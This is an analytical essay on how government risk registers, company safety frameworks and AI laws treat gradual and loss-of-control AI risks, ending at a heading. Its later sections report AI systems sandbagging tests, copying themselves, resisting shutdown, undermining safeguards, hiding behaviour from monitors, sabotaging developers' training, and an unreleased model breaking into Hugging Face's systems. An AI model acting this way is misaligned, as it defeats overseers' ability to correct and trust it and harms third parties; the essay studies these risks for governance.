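Still, an assessor who must choose a tier may rely on one of these dates. Suppose a register labels harm "near" if it could begin within five years, "middle" if within 15 and "far" if later. Suppose also that a catastrophe becomes possible three years after the milestone, and that a safeguard takes six years to build.

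| Forecast | Milestone | Catastrophe possible from | Tier in 2026 | Latest start for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 2050 | 2053 | Far | 2047 |
| Median superforecaster | 2047 | 2050 | Far | 2044 |
| Hassabis's later date | 2029 | 2032 | Middle | 2026 |
| Legg's 65% forecast | 2027 | 2030 | Near | 2024 |

An assessor who used the expert median would put the risk in the "far" tier and see no need to start work on the safeguard for two decades. If Hassabis turned out to be right, the government would have had to start this year. The tier would have been wrong from the beginning, and an annual review might not reveal the error until it was too late to finish the safeguard.

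The assessor can weight the forecasts by probability instead of deciding which forecaster is right. If the government thinks the early dates have a 20% chance of being correct, and that a catastrophe would then have a 5% chance of happening in the first few years, the overall probability is 1%. At a cost of £1,000bn, the expected loss is £10bn, about three times the expected cost of the flood over ten years. A register that records only the median date would leave out all of this loss.

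## Where governments place AI risks

British, Swiss and American officials have largely avoided assigning AI catastrophes to a tier based on when they might happen. Britain describes AI on a separate list without scores, and Switzerland leaves it out of its national risk analysis. The United States commissioned a study with a 30-year horizon, but the study gave no likelihood for AI.

### Britain's two lists

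The UK Government published its current National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. Of its 95 risks, seven are new, according to Defence Online (2026). They cover:

- interference in British democracy
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a wider failure of digital systems
- disruption to the criminal justice system
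- accidental damage to the gas network

AI could contribute to several of these, but none is about an AI system itself causing a catastrophe. The UK Government says in its guide to the register that it monitors how AI affects the listed risks. It gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks, which makes them faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out.

AI has no entry of its own because the government classes it as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that cause damage over many years. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, and the government scores them for likelihood and impact.

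The UK Government puts chronic risks in its Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025, which does not score their likelihood or impact. The government says these risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual probabilistic methods to work well. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. They list 26 chronic risks but have published assessments of only 25, because their work on end-to-end encryption is still under review.

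"Chronic" reasonably describes a growing dependence on AI, but it doesn't fit an AI takeover. A takeover would be a discrete event that called for an emergency response, which makes it an acute risk by the government's own definitions. Treating all AI risks as chronic therefore leaves a takeover without a score, and it appears on neither list unless the chronic entry mentions it.

### What the AI entry covers

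The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, attacks that corrupt training data, and breaches of privacy and copyright. It also covers how criminals and hostile states could use AI for fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. Other risks in the entry include job losses, a shrinking tax base, inequality, energy use and an international AI arms race.

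The entry omits loss of control. Its closest references are a warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures and a mention of "serious and novel security risks". It describes neither an AI system acting against its operators' wishes nor a society that can no longer take back decisions it has handed to machines.

Other entries cover parts of the accumulative scenario that Kasirzadeh described, with separate assessments of disinformation, cyber security, reliance on digital platforms and skills shortages. In the entry on large technology companies, officials warn that these companies could threaten to leave the country unless governments cut their taxes and regulation. But in the published analysis, officials map the links between risks without estimating how much harm the risks could do together.

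The map gives readers a rough way to set priorities. Weak international institutions directly affect more of the other risks than anything else on the list, so the government calls them a key risk to tackle. The government doesn't single out AI in the same way. But the number of links is a poor guide to the size of a catastrophe, since a risk with only one link could still kill millions of people.

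The main limitation here is the government's advice to workshop leaders, not the time horizon. The government suggests that organisations use the analysis to imagine how a scenario might develop over one year, then up to 20 years and beyond, and tells them not to reject ideas as too improbable. But it warns workshop leaders against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That advice is sensible for describing the most likely future, but less helpful for finding catastrophic risks, which are dystopian by definition.

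### How AI ended up on the second list

Before 2023, Britain had one public list:

| Date | What the government published | Treatment of AI and other chronic risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Register of 38 risks | Some chronic risks, such as organised crime, appear beside emergencies |
| 2023 | Register of 89 risks | Chronic risks lose their entries; AI gets a short passage with no score |
| January 2025 | Updated register | A section in the chapter on methods covers chronic risks |
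| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | AI gets its own entry, still with no score |
| July 2026 | Register of 95 risks | AI remains chronic, but officials must show how chronic risks affect acute ones |

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) explains the split between chronic risks and emergencies. Officials wanted the register to be useful to emergency planners, and they argued that chronic risks mostly need changes in policy or strategy, whereas a wildfire or a biological attack needs an emergency response. At the time, they recognised that AI has implications for both kinds of risk.

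In the same edition, the government lengthened the assessment window for non-malicious risks from two years to five. A longer window makes the most difference to risks that grow over time, but the government had just moved many of those out of the register. It then took about two years to publish the replacement. In the meantime, the UK government published the *National Risk Register* (2025), which has a separate section on chronic risks.

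The Chronic Risks Analysis may also become outdated quickly. Ministers promised a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. In the running example, the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would grow 16-fold between 2025 and 2029.

### Loss of control in a third register

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would cover loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps an AI risk register covering "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

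Officials are therefore aware of the risk, but Jarvis did not say how the department rates it, over what period, or whether anyone compares it with pandemics and floods. He also did not say whether the scenarios would go into the national register, and they were not among the additions in July.

A second question was about how the government coordinates departments' preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a science minister, replied in March. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies whether AI could evade human control, and a research fund of up to £27m. He named no committee, plan or lead official for coordinating departments.

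The research is arguably a better response than a register entry without funding, and it shows that a risk can get attention without a national score. But it also leaves knowledge about the risk mainly in one department, while a loss of control could affect power, banking, defence and health care at once.

### Can AI enter the register through other risks?

At every update of the register and of the classified assessment behind it, officials responsible for an acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause it or make it worse. This requirement is the strongest evidence that the two lists are connected. For example, if AI makes cyber attacks more likely, their rating should rise.

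The scoring bands can hide how much AI raises the likelihood of a risk. Suppose AI raises the two-year chance of a serious cyber attack from 6% to 20%. Both figures fall in the 5% to 25% band, so the score stays at 4. A much smaller rise, from 4% to 6%, would increase the score from 3 to 4.

The rule also spreads the effect of AI across many entries. If AI added one percentage point to the probability of ten different £10bn disasters, it would add £1bn to the country's expected loss. The official scoring each disaster would see only £0.1bn of that, which might not change the score. Someone would have to add up the ten contributions to find AI's total effect.

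Only some AI harms fit under the register's existing entries. An AI system that designs a pathogen for terrorists makes a biological attack more likely, and the register already covers such attacks. But a gradual transfer of decisions from ministries to machines doesn't obviously belong under any acute risk until it causes a failure.

Planning for common consequences partly makes up for this. The government accepts that it can't list every danger, so it prepares for effects that many risks share, such as power cuts, contaminated land and mass casualties. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a plan for restarting the electricity grid would be useful whether or not anyone had foreseen an AI-driven attack. But it would do nothing to stop the years of decline that made the attack so damaging, and emergency services may be of little use against a system that is resisting them.

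### Does a separate list protect long-term risks?

Governments have good reason to list chronic risks separately from emergencies. In the running example, the AI catastrophe ranked below the flood on a shared matrix, so anyone working down the ranking would deal with the flood first. On a separate list, a slow-building risk isn't ranked against emergencies. Officials also don't have to invent a five-year probability for a process that may already be under way.

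The two lists still compete for the same money. A minister choosing between flood defences and AI safety can see a score for floods but not for AI. The Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't help with choices between chronic risks either, because it lists AI alongside plant pests and foodborne diseases without showing which could do the most damage. All 26 risks are in effect in one category, which is the most extreme form of range compression.

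Being on the acute list also has practical consequences. The UK government (2025) described several of them in a progress report on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the public investigation into how Britain handled the pandemic:

- The Cabinet Office has written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it would take charge.
- It chairs boards for a number of these risks jointly with the responsible departments, and the boards can take problems to a committee of ministers.
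- If an update raises a risk's impact substantially, that risk becomes a priority for national emergency exercises, with a large one due every year from 2026 to 2030.

These arrangements depend on a risk having a score that can change, and AI has no score. In 2023, for example, the government placed the failure of water infrastructure in its lowest impact category. By 2026 it had moved the risk to the highest category, after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services.

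The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis lists measures against the risk, including the work of the AI Security Institute, but gives no owner or deadlines. The government notes that the measures in the analysis may not represent its current policy. The analysis is not really a risk register, because it has no ratings or owners.

A high rating doesn't guarantee good preparation. British officials had long treated a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country, but they based their planning scenario on influenza and were badly prepared for Covid-19. A score of 5 for AI therefore might not fix the problem, but scored risks do get a set of routines that unscored risks don't.

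### What the critics asked for

In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the longer window but objected that AI was missing from the acute risks. It gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of harms that AI could worsen suddenly. It also asked for a prompt assessment of chronic risks, looking 15 to 25 years ahead and including extreme risks.

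The government has since met part of this request. It has published an assessment of chronic risks, and the exercises it suggests extend about as far ahead as CLTR wanted. It has also told officials to consider how AI affects acute risks. The extreme risks are still largely missing. CLTR also asked the government to name the department responsible for each risk and set deadlines for measures against it, but the AI entry includes neither.

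A House of Lords committee examined the same system in a special inquiry and reported in 2021. The UK government says the inquiry informed the review behind its 2023 reforms. Those reforms included the five-year window and the removal of chronic risks, so they were better for some long-term risks and worse for others.

The Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended a better approach to risk assessment, and the UK government cites the Chronic Risks Analysis as part of its response. The government also promised to review how its classified assessment could give variations on each scenario more prominence, and it is developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The pilot would consider how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios, as well as how much harm each would do. That could suit AI better than the present method, because officials can examine whether the country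 could run its power grid without AI even if they can't agree on how likely that is to be necessary.

### Switzerland ranks by expected loss but leaves AI out

Switzerland's method avoids some of the faults of a British-style matrix. *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (Federal Office for Civil Protection, 2026) combines the likelihood and impact of each hazard into an expected loss in Swiss francs per year, so larger losses count in proportion to their size, which they don't on a matrix. Pandemics and electricity shortages rank far ahead of all other hazards on this measure.

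None of the 44 hazards in the analysis is an AI risk. The analysis includes only hazards that are possible in Switzerland and have already caused a disaster, an emergency or serious damage, there or abroad. These criteria allow a meteor strike to be included but exclude an AI takeover until one has happened somewhere, when adding it would be of little use.

The test is a good way to keep out speculation, and it lets experts base their estimates on real events. But under the test, a risk can be ignored just because it has never happened. In the running example, the AI catastrophe would most likely still not have happened after ten years, even though its yearly probability would have risen to about 10%.

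The choice of scenarios may exclude other extreme risks. Swiss experts assess each hazard at a "major" intensity, which makes hazards easier to compare but leaves out worse versions. The choice of experts could matter too. Of the 265 who took part, 180 came from the public sector and 17 from universities and research bodies. This mix is sensible for floods and power cuts, which public bodies have to manage, but research on AI catastrophes is much more concentrated in universities, specialist institutes and AI companies.

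Health agencies face a similar problem when deciding which threats to include in a register. Kostirko, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, examined 57 publications for Canada's public health agency. Some recommended including unlikely threats with severe consequences. But it was also common to exclude threats with little or no known impact, and to use scores from earlier exercises to pick the threats of greatest concern. Relying on earlier scores puts threats that have never been scored at a disadvantage, however large they are.

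### What other European assessments omit

Like Switzerland, other countries often leave out the largest risks. Boyd and Wilson also examined five national risk assessments and found that each included few or no global catastrophic risks. They report that Kevin Kohler reached the same conclusion from nine assessments.

These findings are about global catastrophes in general. PreventionWeb's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a summary of Kohler's study, lists the five kinds of risk he compared: electricity shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. AI was not one of them, so his comparison can't show how many of the nine countries rated it. Some may have added AI since he published in 2023.

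A national risk assessment may include a hazard but omit its worst form. Norway's assessment mentions in a single sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the planet by several degrees, but doesn't discuss how that would affect the world's food supply. Covid-19 was worse than the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the assessments Kohler studied. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had a top impact category that roughly matched it. In Britain's 2023 register, the top category began at just over 1,000 deaths, and Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the country.

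Officials sometimes leave out AI on the grounds that its probability is too uncertain, but they don't always apply that standard to other hazards. Boyd and Wilson repeat Kohler's example of a severe solar storm. Switzerland put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Although the estimate fell by a factor of 21, Switzerland kept the hazard in its analysis, evidently judging an uncertain number better than none. The two cases aren't equivalent, because solar storms have a physical record that scientists can study.

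European rules allow countries to include long-term and unprecedented risks but do not require it. The European Commission requires countries in its civil protection scheme to report every three years on important cross-border risks and on those with a high impact and low probability. It also advises them to consider even very unlikely hazards if the damage could exceed 0.6% of national income. For an economy of £3,000bn, roughly the size of Britain's, that threshold is £18bn, which the £1,000bn AI catastrophe would far exceed.

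The Commission's advice on time horizons is weaker than Kohler's account suggests. The Commission tells countries to identify risks that may appear within one to five years. It treats horizons of 25 to 35 years as an extra, useful for spotting broad trends, and invites countries with more advanced assessments to share such work. It chose five years because planning an investment to reduce a risk typically takes about that long. The same reasoning implies a longer window for any risk whose safeguards take longer to prepare.

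The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its members and other participating governments between 2022 and 2025 about how they manage critical risks. In its review, it describes a growing number of such risks and stresses the need to anticipate emerging ones better. Deciding which unprecedented risks to include in a national ranking is harder than agreeing that anticipation matters.

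### A 30-year horizon in the United States

The United States has gone furthest in writing a long horizon into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the global catastrophic and existential risks that could arise in the next 30 years. The Act covers human extinction as well as disasters that would severely set back civilisation.

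The department commissioned the work from RAND, a research organisation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, studied six threats and summarised what they could say about the likelihood of each:

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid large enough for global devastation | About once in 10 million years |
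| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; human behaviour is making pandemics more likely |
| AI catastrophe | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

The study takes AI much more seriously than either of the British lists. It considers whether AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and economies, and leave humans without power over their future. But the researchers found little evidence or rigorous modelling from which to estimate a likelihood, and were too uncertain to say with confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade.

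A 30-year window helps with some risks. The chance of a supervolcano eruption rises from about 0.03% over five years to 0.2% over 30, which would move it from well inside the lowest British likelihood band to the edge of the next. A 30-year window would also cover far more of the AI risk in the expert forecasts described earlier than a window ending in 2030. Congress therefore removed the cutoff that hides most of a slow-building risk, but AI still received no numerical estimate.

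This suggests that the assessment window was not the main obstacle. Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, and for AI they had a defensible reason, since a single figure could look far more reliable than it was. But the summary gives a very wide range of estimates for nuclear war, and it could have done the same for AI using forecasts published by 2024, including those from the 2022 tournament. A range would have shown readers how much the experts disagreed and whether even the low estimates were worth acting on.

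The researchers also struggled to fit AI into emergency planning. They list ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as human oversight of important decisions and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. For the other threats, they also list response and recovery measures such as evacuation and food stockpiles, but they write that this category is "not applicable" to AI because its possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Britain's register exists largely to plan responses, so its entry test would probably exclude such a risk.

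### Ranked low, unranked or absent

A government can neglect a risk in its assessments in three ways. It can score the risk and place it low, describe it without a score, or leave it out. The current assessments look like this:

| Assessment | How AI appears | Outcome for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register, 2026 | As something that worsens other risks | Absent |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | In its own entry, without loss of control | AI listed but unranked; loss of control absent |
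| Swiss national risk analysis, 2025 | In none of the 44 hazards | Absent |
| RAND's assessment for the US government, 2024 | As one of six threats, including loss of human power | Listed but unranked |

None of the four assessments gives an AI catastrophe a likelihood score, so none ranks it low. The British science department's own register lists loss of control, but ministers have not disclosed its rating. Four assessments from three countries are a small sample, and other governments may do better.

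The ranking errors in the flood example haven't yet happened to AI in these assessments because officials haven't put it on the matrix. Of the forms of temporal tiering, the entry test has done the most to keep AI out of the British and Swiss rankings, working in Britain together with the separate list. Lengthening the window from five years to 20 would make no difference to AI in either country unless officials also changed which risks they allow in.

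A risk that is ranked low may need a longer time horizon or a better scale. A risk missing from the register needs new criteria for inclusion, and one that is listed but unranked needs someone to commit to an estimate, or at least a range.

If Britain scored loss of control, the result would depend heavily on whom it asked and how it defined a catastrophe. The expert estimates described earlier would support a likelihood score as low as 1 or as high as 4. A likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5 would put AI in the same cell of the risk matrix as a future pandemic.

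Officials would also have to decide whether the risk was malicious. If they treated an AI takeover like an attack, they would assess it over two years instead of five, which would lower its likelihood score in the running example. For malicious risks, assessors weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, so officials would have to decide whether an AI system can have intent before choosing a window.

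## Where companies and AI safety laws place slow-building risks

AI developers have their own rules for deciding which catastrophic risks to track. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such rules in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers may therefore overlook risks that the companies leave out.

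In these documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, a company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models and adds safeguards when one reaches a threshold. Unlike with a risk register, the company doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe within, say, five years, so a short assessment window can't lower a risk's rating. But the company chooses which abilities to test for, and that choice can exclude slow-building risks.

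### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest entry test. The company tracks an AI ability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A risk is net new if nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021. Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria.

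The last test is a form of temporal tiering because it admits risks partly by how fast they do harm. A risk passes if, once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately or the harm is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The table applies all five tests to a sudden harm and an accumulative one. The answers are judgements, not OpenAI's own.

| Test | AI helps terrorists to release a new pathogen | A country gradually becomes unable to run itself without AI |
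|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Arguably |
| Measurable | Largely, by testing what a model knows and can do | Probably not, by testing a model |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, if essential services or the economy collapse |
| Net new | Yes, if the terrorists couldn't have made it otherwise | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Depends on when someone applies the test |

Because the test includes the words "or irremediable", it can cover a harm that takes fifteen years to develop, provided that nobody can then undo it. A test for instantaneous harm alone would exclude every gradual catastrophe.

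OpenAI doesn't explain which stage of a gradual process to assess, and the choice can determine whether a risk passes its test. For example, a ministry might let AI draft its rules. If the outcome being assessed is the ministry's first use of AI, the risk fails the test because the ministry can easily reverse that step. If the outcome is a country that can no longer take back control of its decisions, the risk passes. An assessor who looks only at the present stage would exclude the risk during the years when it is easiest to fix.

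OpenAI has relied on the "irremediable" part of the test at least once. It tracks AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research) partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". But the danger it describes is a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, so this example doesn't show that OpenAI would track a harm that builds over decades.

Slow-building risks are hard to measure, which is probably a bigger obstacle to including them in OpenAI's framework than their speed. OpenAI can test for biological weapons risk by asking a model for help with each stage, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and judging how useful the answers are. But the danger of relying on AI depends on how many organisations adopt it and whether they keep staff who can work without it. The same model could be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, and testing it before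 launch wouldn't reveal the difference. OpenAI could therefore delete its "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion and still have no place for gradual loss of control.

### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

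OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds allow time to prepare safeguards. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if, for example, it lets the company improve its models by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI says the safeguards for Critical will require large investments, so it needs to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High.

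Five other abilities are in "research categories":

- carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in safety tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping someone to make a nuclear or radiological weapon

For these, OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen and develop better tests, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds. This resembles Britain's separate list of chronic risks, though OpenAI's lists are more closely linked. For example, if a model reaches High in any tracked area, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

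OpenAI put nuclear weapons and self-copying AI on its research list because of limits on what it can study, not because of when the harm would arrive. It can't fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information, and it expects the harm from nuclear risks to be substantially greater than from radiological ones. It describes the threat models for self-copying AI as too immature for close tracking.

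Persuasion is on neither list, although OpenAI used to track it. In the original framework, a model was rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Recent models had reached "medium" risk when OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI gives two reasons for the change: many problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria, which require severe harm. OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so the change isn't clear evidence that a risk was dropped because it builds slowly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what OpenAI does instead, including restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

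The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society must respond to AI persuasion but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too. He asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the company's argument, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but the suggestion is sensible because OpenAI created the research categories for risks it can't yet measure well, and it has product usage records that outside researchers lack.

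### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's response to a model called Astra shows how much a company may do when a risk falls in a tracked category. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and kept many of the model's training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

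OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It is hard to know how much the threshold contributed to these decisions, because OpenAI cites both the evidence about Astra and a recent break-in as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

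Both were easy to recognise. One was a security breach with a known date and victim, and the other was evidence that a model might have crossed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. Growing dependence on AI may not produce either kind of evidence until late, and OpenAI has no threshold that would prompt it to look for that dependence.

The tests themselves may change. OpenAI announced in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, but it was still assessing Astra under that framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The improvements OpenAI announced in August mostly concern monitoring, alignment and computer security. These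 could reduce the risk of a takeover, but they would do little about society relying too heavily on AI systems that work as intended.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not require these harms to be sudden. This version of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

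The policy sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

| Threshold | What Anthropic is worried about |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | AI replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily carries out sabotage |
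| Automated research | AI speeds up research enough to threaten security or the balance of power |

The sabotage threshold is the most relevant to slow-building risks. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that causes "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI system working inside an AI company might manipulate how the company trains later systems, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. People might not notice at the time, and the catastrophe might follow years later.

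This wording avoids much of the trouble with time horizons because it treats the increase in probability as the thing to prevent. If an act of sabotage permanently raises the chance of the £1,000bn AI catastrophe from 1% to 6%, the expected loss rises by £50bn that day. An assessor can count that increase immediately, without deciding whether the catastrophe belongs in a "near" or "far" tier.

An assessor still has to judge how much an act changes the odds, which nobody can measure directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this with a structured argument about what the company's models can do, how they behave and whether its safeguards would stop them. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which models underperform across much of their work instead of committing one dramatic act. Anthropic plans to publish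 these reports every three to six months, more often than the yearly reviews in the earlier examples.

The policy still leaves out much of the accumulative hypothesis. Its thresholds concern people who misuse AI, AI that acts against its developers' wishes, and very fast research, but a country could lose the ability to govern itself through AI systems that obeyed every instruction. "Fundamental destabilization of global systems" is broad enough to describe that result, but the process leading to it would not cross any of the four thresholds. Anthropic says its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society address risks outside the policy. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself, and doesn't promise to follow them alone.

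Google DeepMind's framework also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which it calls "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) tightened their definitions to focus on the threats that need the strictest measures. The company applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold, which helps when a safeguard takes a long time to prepare. In April 2026, it added a new kind of threshold in some areas, called "tracked capability levels". Its 2025 update also introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies made opposite choices about similar risks, which suggests that the choice depends on how a company defines the harm as well as on the nature of the risk.

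### California's single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with this law and European rules. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1bn of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

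These thresholds are far lower than the ones in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal definition therefore admits much smaller harms but restricts their shape:

| Harm from AI | Total loss | Would it meet the $1bn single-incident threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber attack destroys power equipment | $1.5bn | Yes |
| Criminals defraud 100,000 people of $50,000 each, in separate frauds | $5bn | No, unless the frauds count together as one incident |
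| An economy slowly loses the ability to operate without AI | $500bn | No, unless one incident causes enough of the loss |

Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 would fall partly within the definition. The final cyber attack on the power grids is an incident, and a developer would have to consider the risk of its model contributing to one. The years of decline before the attack don't count as an incident, so a developer could assess the attack carefully and never consider whether its other products were making societies less able to survive it.

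Companies can cover more risks than the law requires, but they can usually also stop doing so. OpenAI defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and treats single-incident harms as one part of that, so this definition could include gradual harms. Anthropic declines to base its policy on SB 53's definition and handles the legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

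### Europe's four risks

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risks more broadly, to include foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm doesn't have to come from one incident. A Code of Practice describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their obligations. It names four risks they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

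OpenAI includes all four in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. European rules are at least part of the reason manipulation returned, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its other framework. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and divides each into three tiers, but it has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

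OpenAI's reason is that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is a good argument for harms that appear only after months of use, such as an influence campaign or the gradual isolation of a user. But the company has to monitor the right outcomes. If it looks for coordinated propaganda accounts, it could miss millions of ordinary users who are slowly becoming less willing to trust anyone but a chatbot.

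The loss-of-control category is also narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The category's highest tier describes a model that surpasses leading experts, works alone for long periods and can hide its behaviour from monitors, which fits a takeover well. But a ministry that could switch off its AI at any moment, and had no staff left to do the work, would still be in control under this definition, even though switching off the AI might shut down essential services.

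The Code does require developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates, and they must explain their assumptions. If a developer expected to reach the top tier in 18 months but needed two years to build the necessary safeguards, it would know that the safeguards would be ready six months too late. The tier tables in OpenAI's public framework contain no dates, though the framework is only a summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps for European regulators.

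This duty addresses the lead-time problem for risks that depend on what a model can do. It helps much less with dependence on AI, which could keep growing for years after developers stopped releasing more capable models.

### Why lawmakers define risks by events

A law has to be clear enough for companies to know when they have broken it. SB 53 requires companies to report serious safety incidents, and a reporting deadline needs a start date. An official can ask when a company learned of a security breach and whether it reported the breach in time. It would be much harder to decide when a company should have reported that the public had become too dependent on its products.

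Harm is also easier to measure when it happens in a single event. Suppose a country has about 10,000 deaths a year from some cause, and chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about 100. If an AI product caused 51 more deaths over the year, each in a different town, nobody could detect them in the national figures, but investigators would start work the same day if all 51 happened in one hospital on one afternoon.

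They would also have a good chance of finding out who was responsible, because they could examine the hospital's software and records and identify the company that supplied the system. With gradual dependence, hundreds of developers and thousands of customers might each have contributed a little. Any one developer could truthfully argue that the outcome would have been almost the same without its product.

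These are strong reasons for using incidents to decide who has to report or pay a penalty, but weaker reasons for using them to decide which risks a company should study. A company can investigate whether its customers are losing important skills without anyone first proving that the company caused the loss. SB 53 uses the single-incident definition to set the scope of the frameworks that developers must publish, so it also influences which risks they examine in advance.

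Lawmakers can regulate gradual harm in other ways. Air-quality rules limit the average concentration of fine particles over a year, and officials can enforce the limit without identifying the day when pollution made someone ill. A comparable rule for AI might require hospitals or power companies to show once a year that they could operate without it. It would apply mainly to the organisations that use AI, since they decide how many trained staff to keep. There is no agreed measure of dependence on AI yet, so lawmakers may find it easier to require a demonstration than to set a numerical limit.

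### What ordinary companies reveal

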